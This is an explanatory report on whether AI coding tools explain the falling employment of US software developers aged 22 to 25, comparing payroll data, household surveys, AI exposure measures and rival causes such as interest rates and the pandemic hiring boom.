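# AI and entry-level software jobs: what has happened to junior developers, and whether automation of computer work threatens whole occupations

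## What exactly is being claimed, and how is it measured?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, employment of software developers in their early twenties has fallen in the United States, while older developers have fared better. Developers adopted AI coding tools over the same period, and many people link the decline to these tools. Some also argue that if AI can replace beginners who work on computers, it will eventually replace everyone who does, and that robots will then replace workers in warehouses and on building sites. Economists have closely studied the decline and its possible link to AI, using payroll files, government surveys and records of how people use AI. The broader predictions rest much more on arguments about what AI will be able to do.

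### Three claims

The *hiring claim* is that AI coding tools have reduced hiring of junior developers. These are software workers at the start of their careers, whom researchers identify by age (usually 22 to 25) or job level. The *computer-work claim* is that AI can automate every terminal-based job, meaning one whose inputs and outputs can all pass through a computer. The *robot claim* is that better machines will extend this automation to physical work.

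The hiring claim is about cause and effect in the recent past, while the computer-work claim is about what a technology can do, now or eventually. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) makes an early and cautious version of the second claim, that current trends, taken to their limit, suggest language models may be able to carry out "any task typically performed at a computer". This is a claim about tasks, and extending it to jobs requires a further inference.

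The hiring claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose AI writes routine functions and tests well enough that a team of six experienced developers no longer wants to hire two beginners, but the AI cannot work out what a client needs or maintain a large system for a year. Junior hiring would fall, but most computer jobs would remain.

Conversely, AI might be able to do all computer work, but if most companies had not yet reorganized around the new tools, the fall in junior hiring might still come from high interest rates. Cheaper software might also sell so well that companies employ more developers. That depends on demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Crane and Soto (2026) point out in *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve Board paper, that making coders faster reduces the number employed if demand for coding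 is inelastic, but could increase it if demand is elastic. We can't tell from theory alone which will happen.

The claim about robots needs its own evidence because it depends on robotic hands, sensors and the price of machines. Eloundou and colleagues found that their scores for exposure to language models correlate negatively with an older measure of exposure to robots. The two technologies mostly affect different occupations, so a finding about programmers is little evidence about roofers. Robots could also transform warehouses while people continued to do much office work.

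### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is one unit of work within a job, such as writing a test or meeting a client. A job is one person's position with one employer. An occupation is a category of jobs in official statistics and consists of a set of tasks. Most research in this field takes its tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database; the version that Eloundou and colleagues used lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) note that new technology can change an occupation's tasks without shrinking the occupation, and that such changes have historically been gradual.

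Official statistics also split the people who write software into two main occupations, which headlines often confuse. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* profile, programmers write, modify and test code, turning other people's designs into instructions for a machine. The agency counted 121,200 of them in 2024 and projected a 6% decline by 2034. According to its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* profile, software developers analyze what users need and design software to meet those needs, and some also write the code. They held 1,717,800 jobs in 2025, and the agency expects 10% growth by 2035.

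So a headline about vanishing "programmers" may describe a small occupation that was shrinking long before AI could code. Fortune (2025) reported that US programming jobs peaked above 700,000 in the early 2000s and have since fallen to about half that. The St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Employed full time*, based on a household survey, shows full-time programmers falling from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007. Some of the decline may be relabeling, since programmers' and developers' duties overlap and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects some higher-skilled programming tasks to move to developers.

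The count also depends on the source. Data USA's *Computer programmers* page, which draws on census data from households, gives 297,506 programmers for 2024, well over twice the Bureau's figure for the same year. People describing their own work evidently use the word "programmer" more broadly than the Bureau's classifiers do.

Even the task lists can mislead. O\*NET's list for software developers emphasizes designing software and meeting clients, which makes it look as if developers hardly code. Developers' own accounts of their duties suggested otherwise, so the economists Crane and Soto overrode the database and counted them as coders. Measures of AI exposure that rely on O\*NET tasks start from the same list.

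### Hires, separations and headcount

Headcount is a stock, the number of people employed at a given time. Hires and separations are flows, the numbers of people joining and leaving. Headcount at the end of a year equals headcount at the start, plus hires, minus separations. A large change in one flow can therefore leave headcount almost unchanged.

In a hypothetical occupation of 10,000 developers, 1,200 are juniors, aged 22 to 25. In a normal year, 1,000 people leave and employers hire 1,000, including 400 juniors. The number of juniors stays the same because each year 100 leave the occupation and another 300 turn 26. Employers then halve their junior hiring and change nothing else.

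| | Normal year | Year of the cut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors hired | 400 | 200 | −50% |
| Juniors employed at year's end | 1,200 | 1,000 | −17% |
| All developers employed at year's end | 10,000 | 9,800 | −2% |

If 150 experienced developers who would normally have left also stay because few other employers are hiring, total headcount ends at 9,950, down 0.5%. There have been no layoffs, but new graduates have half as many openings to apply for. Reporters could use correct figures from this same year to describe it as a collapse, a marked decline or business as usual.

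*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the US payroll company ADP to compare 22-to-25-year-olds in more and less AI-exposed occupations. By June 2026, employment in the more exposed group was 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as the less exposed group since November 2022. The gap came from slower hiring. A wave of layoffs would have raised separations, but separations fell, and among young workers they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. The paper found no sign of economy-wide job loss.

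Unemployment figures can miss this kind of change. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, pointed out in its labor market study that many young people who fail to get a first job have no previous occupation for a survey to record, and that some go back to school or stop looking.

### Two ways to measure exposure

To test whether AI is behind a change in employment, researchers usually compare occupations with high and low AI exposure. Exposure is either the share of an occupation's tasks that researchers rate as ones AI could do or speed up, or the share that people are recorded using AI for. It does not measure job loss.

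The best-known ratings come from Eloundou and colleagues. Human annotators and the language model GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs to do each task at the same quality. In the version most studies use, a task scores 1 if the model alone would achieve this, ½ if it would also require additional software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is a weighted average of its tasks' scores. By design, the score does not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces the worker.

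The score depends heavily on the ½ weight given to tasks that need extra software. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which a model can speed up four on its own and four only with software that hasn't been built yet. Its score is 0.6, but it would be 0.4 if the second group counted for nothing and 0.8 if it counted in full. In the original study, a language model alone could speed up about 15% of US workers' tasks, and the share rose to 47 to 56% when the software counted in full. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rebuilt the index with newer models and calibrated it to actual use. They found that the weight determines whether their version counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 one. They argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on how much unrealized potential one wants to call exposure today.

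The main usage record is the Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025. It matches anonymized conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks and sorts the conversations into automation use, where AI does the task in place of a worker, and complementary use, where AI helps a worker do it. Its strength is that it describes real behavior, but it covers only one company's customers. In one release, Anthropic saw more than 3,000 different work tasks, and the ten most common, mostly related to coding, made up 24% of conversations.

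Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business ones, but only 3.4% of US employment. They ran the same employment regression twice, basing the exposure score first on consumer conversations and then on business ones. The two estimates had opposite signs at every release they could compare, which makes them a weak basis for any claim about the whole workforce.

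Crane and Soto compared the most exposed fifth of employment under each approach and found that only about half of it overlapped. For coders, however, more than 98% of employment falls in the top group on either measure. The choice of measure therefore matters little for the hiring claim about developers, but a good deal for claims about which other occupations come next.

Exposure measures differ in their levels as well as their rankings. In March 2026 Anthropic published a hybrid measure called observed exposure, which counts a task only if it is feasible according to the 2023 ratings and Claude users do it often enough at work. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, but Claude use covered 33%. Coverage was 75% for computer programmers and zero for 30% of all workers. One example of the gap between ratings and use is authorizing drug refills, which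 raters scored as fully exposed but Anthropic had never seen Claude do. Such a gap could be due to legal limits, missing software, the need for human checking or the model's inability to do the task. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) sensibly treats ratings and usage as complements, on the grounds that they measure different things.

However, Mouchel and colleagues point out that the hybrid measure gives a zero to any task the 2023 ratings ruled out, no matter how much people use Claude for it. The two measures therefore agree partly because Anthropic built the 2023 ratings into its own.

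In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combine five measures of both types into four levels, from low to very high. The bureau warns that a high level does not predict job losses or wages. All five measures also treat tasks as independent, so they don't account for jobs in which one hard-to-automate task holds up the rest.

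### What each kind of data can show

Payroll records give exact monthly headcounts by age and job title, which is why the ADP study has been so influential. But they cover only ADP's clients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their ADP sample leans toward large firms and that about 30% of job titles were missing before they filled in what they could.

Household surveys aim to represent the entire population, including people without work. The monthly Current Population Survey includes so few young workers in any one occupation that its estimates for them fluctuate widely. The American Community Survey is far larger, but it is annual and its results arrive late.

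Employer tax records, such as those behind the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, cover nearly every payroll job and are a good check on totals. But the published counts are broken down by industry and place, and lack the combined breakdown by age and occupation needed to test the hiring claim.

Online career profiles show people's job levels and moves between employers, which makes them useful for comparing companies that adopted AI with those that didn't. But people write their own profiles, and many update them late or don't have one.

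Job postings change quickly when employers change their plans, but not every posting leads to a hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI itself leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling.

### From code completion to coding agents

The term "AI coding tools" has covered quite different products over these years. GitHub Copilot, which was available before ChatGPT, suggests snippets of code as a developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects them. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, let people describe a problem in ordinary words and paste the answer into their program. Crane and Soto think its release was probably when most managers first saw what the technology might mean for productivity.

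AI coding agents, which can carry out a whole programming task, have spread since 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code, which Yin and Ogut say launched in March 2025, can open a project's files, make a change, run the tests and try again if they fail. OpenAI has a rival called Codex. According to The Decoder, coding was still the top use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%, and was moving from the chat window to the interface that other software uses to call the model, with Claude Code a growing share. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

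Employment of young developers was already falling when the available AI tools were code completion and chat, so agents cannot have caused the early decline. Studies of code completion may also be of little use for explaining hiring at companies that use agents. The 2023 exposure ratings, still a standard measure in 2026, predate agents too.

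## How far has employment of young software developers fallen?

In payroll records from ADP's clients, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. The 19% gap in the previous section is a different measure that covers young workers in all highly exposed occupations, including accountants and receptionists. Government survey data show a much smaller divergence across the whole economy, but a similar one in the group of industries that includes most software companies. The total number of people who write code for a living has kept growing, though far more slowly than before 2022.

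### The payroll panel

ADP runs payroll for companies that employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only the records of firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They counted full-time employees under 70. ADP had already matched its roughly 7,000 standardized job titles to official occupations, which the researchers ranked by the 2023 exposure ratings and split into fifths. Software developers are in the most exposed fifth, along with accountants, customer service representatives and receptionists. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, home health aides and plumbers.

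Holding the set of firms fixed stops the count from jumping whenever a large company joins or leaves ADP, but it also excludes firms founded after January 2021 and firms that have closed since. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this fixed panel rose 6.3%, about twice the 3.1% rise in national nonfarm payrolls. In a sample that lets firms enter and leave, ADP employment fell 3.7%. The contrast between more and less exposed young workers looks similar in both samples, but the employment totals are a poor guide to the labor market as a whole.

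### How the 19% gap arises

Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the panel fell only about 2% between November 2022 and June 2026. Their employment fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI but grew about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

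The 19% is the fall in employment in more exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these workers lost their jobs. Employment in the more exposed jobs fell by 11%, and the gap is wider than that because employment in the less exposed jobs grew.

The 11% also depends on how Brynjolfsson and colleagues handled missing job titles, many of which they filled in from the same worker's earlier or later records. With those additions, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth was 12% below its November 2022 level in June 2026. Without those additions, it was 8% below. The researchers rightly note that the pattern holds either way, but the difference matters to anyone quoting an exact figure.

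Employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10%. The researchers also compared the most and least exposed fifths at each age, using a smaller panel of firms with records going back to 2018.

| Age | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth minus growth in the least exposed, November 2022 to June 2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 |
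| 26–30 | −4.8 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 |

Each estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, so only the one for the youngest group is clearly different from zero. However, in the main panel, which starts in 2021, workers aged 26 to 30 show a statistically significant shortfall of about 7 points, so the cutoff at 25 is less sharp than these estimates suggest.

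The researchers counted a worker as a new hire if he or she had not been at the firm the month before. Hiring rates have fallen since 2022 at every age and every level of exposure, but they fell further for young people in exposed occupations. A general hiring freeze might have hurt this group most anyway, because exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and employment in that age group depends heavily on new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the sample of younger workers is small and volatile.

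Base pay growth has differed little between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay after inflation grew a little more slowly in the more exposed jobs, but workers of all ages saw this slower growth. Starting pay for young hires shows no clear relationship with exposure. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid occupations such as software, so employers may have cut compensation in ways that don't appear in the data.

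Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell in all four census regions, by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It also fell more in states where people use Claude heavily relative to the size of the workforce. This fits the explanation that AI caused the decline, though those states may differ from others in many other ways.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and in November 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 16%. Both estimates adjusted for shocks to individual firms by comparing more and less exposed workers within the same firm. The 19% figure is a raw comparison, so reading it as a continuation of the earlier estimates can misstate the trend. On the raw measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, or a little under 0.4 percentage points a month. Fortune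 (2026) put the pace at roughly half a point a month.

The within-firm estimates have meanwhile become less solid. When the researchers improved their occupation codes and repeated the calculation with the original rules for selecting firms, the estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the next fifth held up. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about AI's role and about how well the sample represents the country.

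### Developers on their own

The researchers' estimate for the most exposed young workers barely changes when they exclude all computer occupations, so the 19% gap would exist without software developers. The latest figure they state in text for developers alone is older. In slides for a January 2026 conference, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 20% since late 2022, based on payroll data through September 2025.

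*Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) later reported the fall as nearly 20% "from 2024", citing CNBC's account of Stanford's AI Index, but the researchers' own slides measure it from late 2022. A 20% fall over almost three years averages about 8% a year, whereas the same fall from 2024 would be much faster.

The August 2026 paper extends the developer series to June 2026, but only as a chart. The public version of the data, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026), is also a chart, which the lab updates monthly. In July 2026 the lab described large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth at all older ages. It also reported that the decline among young workers in exposed occupations in general was still deepening. Twenty percent is therefore best read as the fall up to September 2025, with no sign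 of a recovery by the following summer.

Young developers are a partial exception to the flat trend in base pay. After ChatGPT's release, their pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay, though the difference later narrowed. This could have happened even if employers didn't want young developers more. If companies mostly stopped hiring lower-paid beginners, the average pay of the remaining young developers would increase even if nobody got a raise.

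### How the payroll data compare with national surveys

Even a real decline among ADP's clients may not be typical of other employers. The monthly Current Population Survey is too small to check this, because it includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a given month. Estimates for this group often change by 20% or more from one month to the next, which is as much as the decline the survey would need to detect.

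The American Community Survey is large enough for this comparison, though its latest data are for 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew 2.2 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more, so employment in the two groups may have grown at the same rate. In the payroll panel, the shortfall over the same period was 13.2 points.

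Brynjolfsson and colleagues first checked whether the survey and the payroll data cover different kinds of workers. When they restricted the survey to full-time civilian employees, as in the payroll data, its gap fell only from 2.2 to 1.9 points. They then compared the two sources industry by industry.

| Industry group | Share of young workers, survey | Share of young workers, ADP | Gap in survey (points) | Gap in ADP (points) |
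|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 22% | 34% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Manufacturing and other goods production | 20% | 23% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 21% | 18% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

The first row is the most relevant to software developers because it includes software publishers and computer systems design firms. In these industries, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell 8% within two years in the survey and 6% in the payroll panel. The survey's interval for the gap is wide, from 7 to 35 points, but it excludes zero. These results are good evidence that the divergence in white-collar services is not just a result of which firms use ADP.

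ADP's panel has too many workers from these industries and too few from education, health and government. However, a rough calculation from the table suggests that giving its industries their national weights would shrink its overall gap by only about 2 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers pulling far ahead of the others and the payroll panel shows them falling behind.

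Part of that contrast may come from the survey. The Census Bureau weights each respondent to stand for a number of people, and for 2024 it revised the population totals behind those weights, mainly because it had a better way to estimate migration. The revision mostly affected people who are not the householder, such as young adults living with their parents. These non-householders make up 73% of young workers in the least exposed fifth of occupations and 62% in the most exposed fifth. Their weights fell more, so employment in less exposed occupations probably grew more than the survey showed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights, the survey's gap for full-time employees rose from 1.9 to 4.2 points, which still leaves about 9 points of the contrast unexplained.

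Young workers may also have moved to employers outside ADP's fixed set of firms. If large, established firms stopped hiring beginners while new companies took them on, the ADP data would show a fall that the survey would not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this as a particular concern and advise against applying the size of their estimates to the whole economy. There is more agreement on the direction of the change, including from Tucker's study of government records. The survey data also stop in 2024, and the payroll gap between the most and least exposed fifths has since widened to more than 20 points, so later waves of the survey are needed to show whether the same has happened nationally.

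These declines are consistent with studies that find no effect on total employment, because young workers hold a small share of jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) notes that the Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment in the monthly household survey. In Stanford's ADP sample, workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of jobs in November 2022. Since then, employment across all ages in that sample has grown 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth and 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has fallen 3.8% a year in the most exposed fifth and grown 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

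### Coders of all ages

Crane and Soto asked whether employment of coders of all ages has slowed. They defined coders using O\*NET's rating of how important programming is to each occupation, on a scale from 1 to 5, with a cutoff of 2.76. Ten occupations in the Current Population Survey qualify, and together they made up 3.7% of US employment in 2022. The largest are software developers (1.37%) and a category for computer scientists and web developers (1.24%). Computer programmers make up 0.29%, and the rest include network and database administrators and physicists. Computer and information systems managers, who score 2.75, fall just below the cutoff.

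Employment in these occupations grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and about 1% a year afterwards. Growth continued in industries where coders are a small part of the workforce, but stopped where they make up more than a tenth.

That slowdown could simply mean that coders work in industries that ran into trouble. About a third of them work in computer systems design, which largely consists of contract software and IT work. Crane and Soto therefore estimated how coder employment would have changed if each industry had kept coders as a constant share of its staff:

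expected coder growth = sum over industries of (share of all coders who work in the industry × growth of the industry's other employment)

Suppose half of all coders work for software companies and half for banks. If employment in other occupations grows 4% at the software companies and 2% at the banks, expected coder growth is 3%. If coder employment grows only 1%, the 2-point gap comes from a change in the mix of people those industries employ, rather than from weak growth in the industries themselves. The method assumes that when demand falls or borrowing becomes more expensive, an industry shrinks all its occupations in proportion. That is a reasonable approximation, but it would fail if, say, high interest rates led companies to cancel new software projects while keeping their accountants.

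| Coders working in | Annual growth before | Annual growth after | Growth relative to expected, before | Growth relative to expected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% | −1.0 points | −4.2 points |
| Coder-intensive industries | 6.1% | −0.1% | −2.4 points | −5.9 points |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% | +0.6 points | −2.4 points |

The main result is in the first row, where the shortfall from expected growth widened from 1.0 to 4.2 points a year. Crane and Soto attribute this slowdown of about 3 points a year to something specific to coders. As a check, they ran the same test on the occupations with the least recorded AI use and found no significant change over the full period. Coders' average wages also show no break in 2022, so any adjustment has come through the number of jobs, as in the ADP data.

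The timing is less clear. Coder employment falls significantly behind its expected path only from the middle of 2024. Crane and Soto find this plausible, since employers would have needed time to see what the tools could do. But a statistical test that doesn't assume a date for the break puts it in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. They suspect that the test is combining the end of the pandemic with a later AI effect, but the sample is too noisy to tell. The result also depends on who counts as a coder. When they made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance.

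Crane and Soto make a rough estimate that 500,000 more coder jobs would exist if nothing specific to coders had changed. They start with about 5.7 million coder jobs in late 2022 and apply a 3% annual shortfall for three years, which gives 5.735 million × (1 − 0.97³). Some commentary cites their paper as showing that AI destroyed 500,000 coding jobs, but they don't interpret the number that way. Coder employment rose over these years, so the estimate counts jobs that were never created. Many of the people who might have taken those jobs would have found other work, perhaps in occupations that now use more coding, and the calculation ignores any jobs that higher productivity creates elsewhere.

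Crane and Soto also convert an earlier version of the Stanford results into an economy-wide number and get about 475,000. This is close to their figure for coders, but the match offers only limited support for either number because they cover different groups. The Stanford-based number covers people aged 22 to 25 in all exposed occupations, while the other covers coders of every age, so they overlap only for young coders. Crane and Soto call both conversions crude.

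Together, the two studies suggest that the software workforce is still growing slowly but that employment of its youngest members is falling. ADP Research, the research arm of the payroll company ADP, used payroll data to report that the United States employed fewer software developers overall in January 2024 than six years earlier. The household survey, however, shows employment in coding occupations growing rapidly for most of that period. This discrepancy is another reason to treat ADP's figures for a single occupation with some care.

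### Official counts, postings and graduates

The official counts of programmers and developers in the previous section cover workers of all ages, so they cannot show whether employment of beginners has fallen. Comparing them with the household survey does not reveal a trend either, because the two sources classify workers so differently. Crane and Soto's shares for 2022 imply about five developers for every programmer, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' counts imply about fourteen.

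Job postings for software developers have begun to recover. Crane and Soto note that these postings on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, then stayed mostly flat from 2024. According to more recent Indeed figures in Tech Times UK, they rose almost 15% between late February 2025 and October 2026, while postings in general fell 7%. Developer postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

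Beginners seem to have gained little from this recovery. Senior positions accounted for 71% of the growth in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title, some of them also senior, accounted for 37%. These figures are shares of the growth, so they don't measure how many of all current openings suit a beginner. They fit the payroll data, in which employment is rising among older developers and falling among young ones.

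Unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates is about 7.1%, according to an Associated Press analysis in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026). Recent graduates in philosophy and art history have higher employment rates. The article attributes the high unemployment partly to the huge number of students who chose computing during the boom years. A surge of graduates can raise unemployment even if employers hire as many as before, so this figure alone is weak evidence that companies want fewer juniors. But a surge of graduates cannot explain why fewer young developers are employed than before.

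Colleges told the Associated Press that most of their graduates eventually find jobs, increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI and less often at the technology giants. One student sent out hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI. If many graduates take jobs like these, some will work at small firms that ADP's panel covers poorly, or under a title other than software developer. The payroll data would then overstate the damage to their careers, but not the fall in junior developer jobs at the firms in the panel.

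Graduates as a whole have not seen a comparable decline in employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey to examine unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the labor market. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without a degree. To include people who had given up looking for work, they also counted those who said they wanted a job. This raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The result is evidence against a general collapse in graduate hiring. It is weaker evidence about software, because computing graduates are a small part of the total and a sharp rise in their unemployment could easily go undetected in the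 average.

### Evidence from other countries

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reproduced the Stanford team's results in Denmark, where young workers in exposed occupations also fell behind. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) cites research that finds similar negative effects in Britain on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs, beginning in 2022. Both comparisons cover exposed occupations in general and give no separate figure for junior developers.

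They do make it harder to blame something peculiar to the United States, such as its tax treatment of software development or the clients of one payroll company. But the Danish study also complicates the case that AI is responsible. Humlum and Vestergaard found that changes in employment at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If the tools were reducing demand for young workers, one would expect some difference between firms that encourage their use and firms that don't.

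## Could interest rates, the pandemic boom or remote work explain the fall?

In 2022, when developers' main AI tool was code completion, several other changes affected the jobs that score highest on AI exposure. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, technology companies ended a pandemic hiring spree, and a new tax rule made software developers more expensive to employ. Many people who had started working from home in 2020 were still doing so. Each of these could have reduced junior hiring even without AI. But a full explanation also has to account for the age pattern, the range of occupations, and why the gap was still widening in June 2026.

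In the payroll data, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of the rival explanations by repeating that comparison among occupations that shared another characteristic, such as similar sensitivity to interest rates. If that characteristic were the real cause, most of the gap should disappear.

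| Characteristic held constant | Shortfall in the most exposed occupations (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job postings that offer remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and college share together | 8.0 | 5.7 |

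Only education makes a large difference. But each test depends on how well it measures the rival cause, and all of them cover exposed occupations in general, not just software.

### The pandemic boom

Technology companies hired heavily in 2020 and 2021, and some of the later fall may be a correction. If so, employment in jobs exposed to AI should have risen relative to other jobs during the pandemic, started falling before ChatGPT's release, and stopped falling once it returned to its pre-pandemic level.

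Conditions in AI-exposed occupations began to worsen before ChatGPT's release. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the probability that a worker in a given state and occupation group is claiming benefits. This risk is typically 20 to 80% lower in highly exposed occupations, such as computing, than in barely exposed ones, such as construction. The gap widened during the pandemic, then shrank sharply from early 2022, and in some quarters since 2023 it has vanished. Unemployment risk in the exposed occupations leveled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI were displacing more and more people, one would expect that risk to have kept rising.

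GitHub Copilot became available to the general public in June 2022, but it probably did not cause this early deterioration, because unemployment risk also rose early in legal and office jobs.

Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern among new graduates, using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely to start in jobs highly exposed to AI than earlier classes at the same stage, and the gap appeared before ChatGPT's release. These graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a broader problem than AI exposure.

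The unemployment records are weaker evidence about what happened later. They mostly cover people who have lost a job, whereas the decline in the payroll data came from reduced hiring. Graduates who haven't found a job usually can't claim benefits, so junior hiring could have kept falling while claims stayed flat. The records also combine computing workers of all ages. In a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment risk for computing workers did rise after ChatGPT's release, and Frank and colleagues accept that timing alone can't rule out AI as a cause there.

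Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see the boom in their own data, using firms with records going back to 2018. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The pandemic gain was roughly gone by November 2022, and the further 17-point fall took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. It would be unusual for a correction to have an overshoot that is still growing after three and a half years, though corrections can overshoot, for example if companies already have plenty of developers with two years' experience and hire no beginners for a year or two.

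The gap shrinks only slightly when the researchers leave out technology firms. This is good evidence that the end of the technology boom doesn't explain what happened to young accountants and receptionists. It is much weaker evidence about developers, because many of them work at the firms left out.

For software, the boom probably matters more. The Economic Policy Institute, a labor-oriented think tank, reports in *Class of 2026* that employment in the information sector fell 8.5% between 2023 and 2026, leaving it only 2.0% below its 2019 level. More than three quarters of the loss therefore reversed gains made between 2019 and 2023. The sector includes software publishers, but also other industries such as film and telecommunications.

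### Interest rates

Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce the present value of profits that are years away. Companies that spend heavily on software before earning anything from it therefore have reason to hire less. In March 2022, the Federal Reserve began its sharpest series of rate increases in four decades.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that rising interest rates explain the early decline better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI tools. In 238 million US job postings, they found that openings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in these occupations, but under 2% in the least exposed fifth, are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, industries that Iscenko and Curto Millet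 consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

They also doubt that companies could have acted on AI so quickly. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. The business version of ChatGPT, with its promises about data security, did not come out until that August. Late in 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

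Employers could have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, even before they had any use for it. In an experiment cited by Frank and colleagues, though, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

Interest rates affect employers' decisions about workers of every age, so this explanation has to account for why the youngest lost most. Iscenko and Curto Millet use arithmetic to show how a general hiring freeze could cause this. If an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, 400 of them are aged 22 to 25. If employers then hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year, the 100 oldest juniors turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them, which leaves 300 juniors, a fall of 25%. Each older group loses its 100 oldest workers but gains 100 from the group below, so its size stays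 the same.

This is an important warning about any study of a narrow age group, but it doesn't explain the later years. If hiring returned to normal after the freeze, the number of juniors would stay at 300 until the missing class turned 26, then return to 400. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, so junior hiring in exposed jobs must have stayed weak for years, even as interest rates stabilized and then fell.

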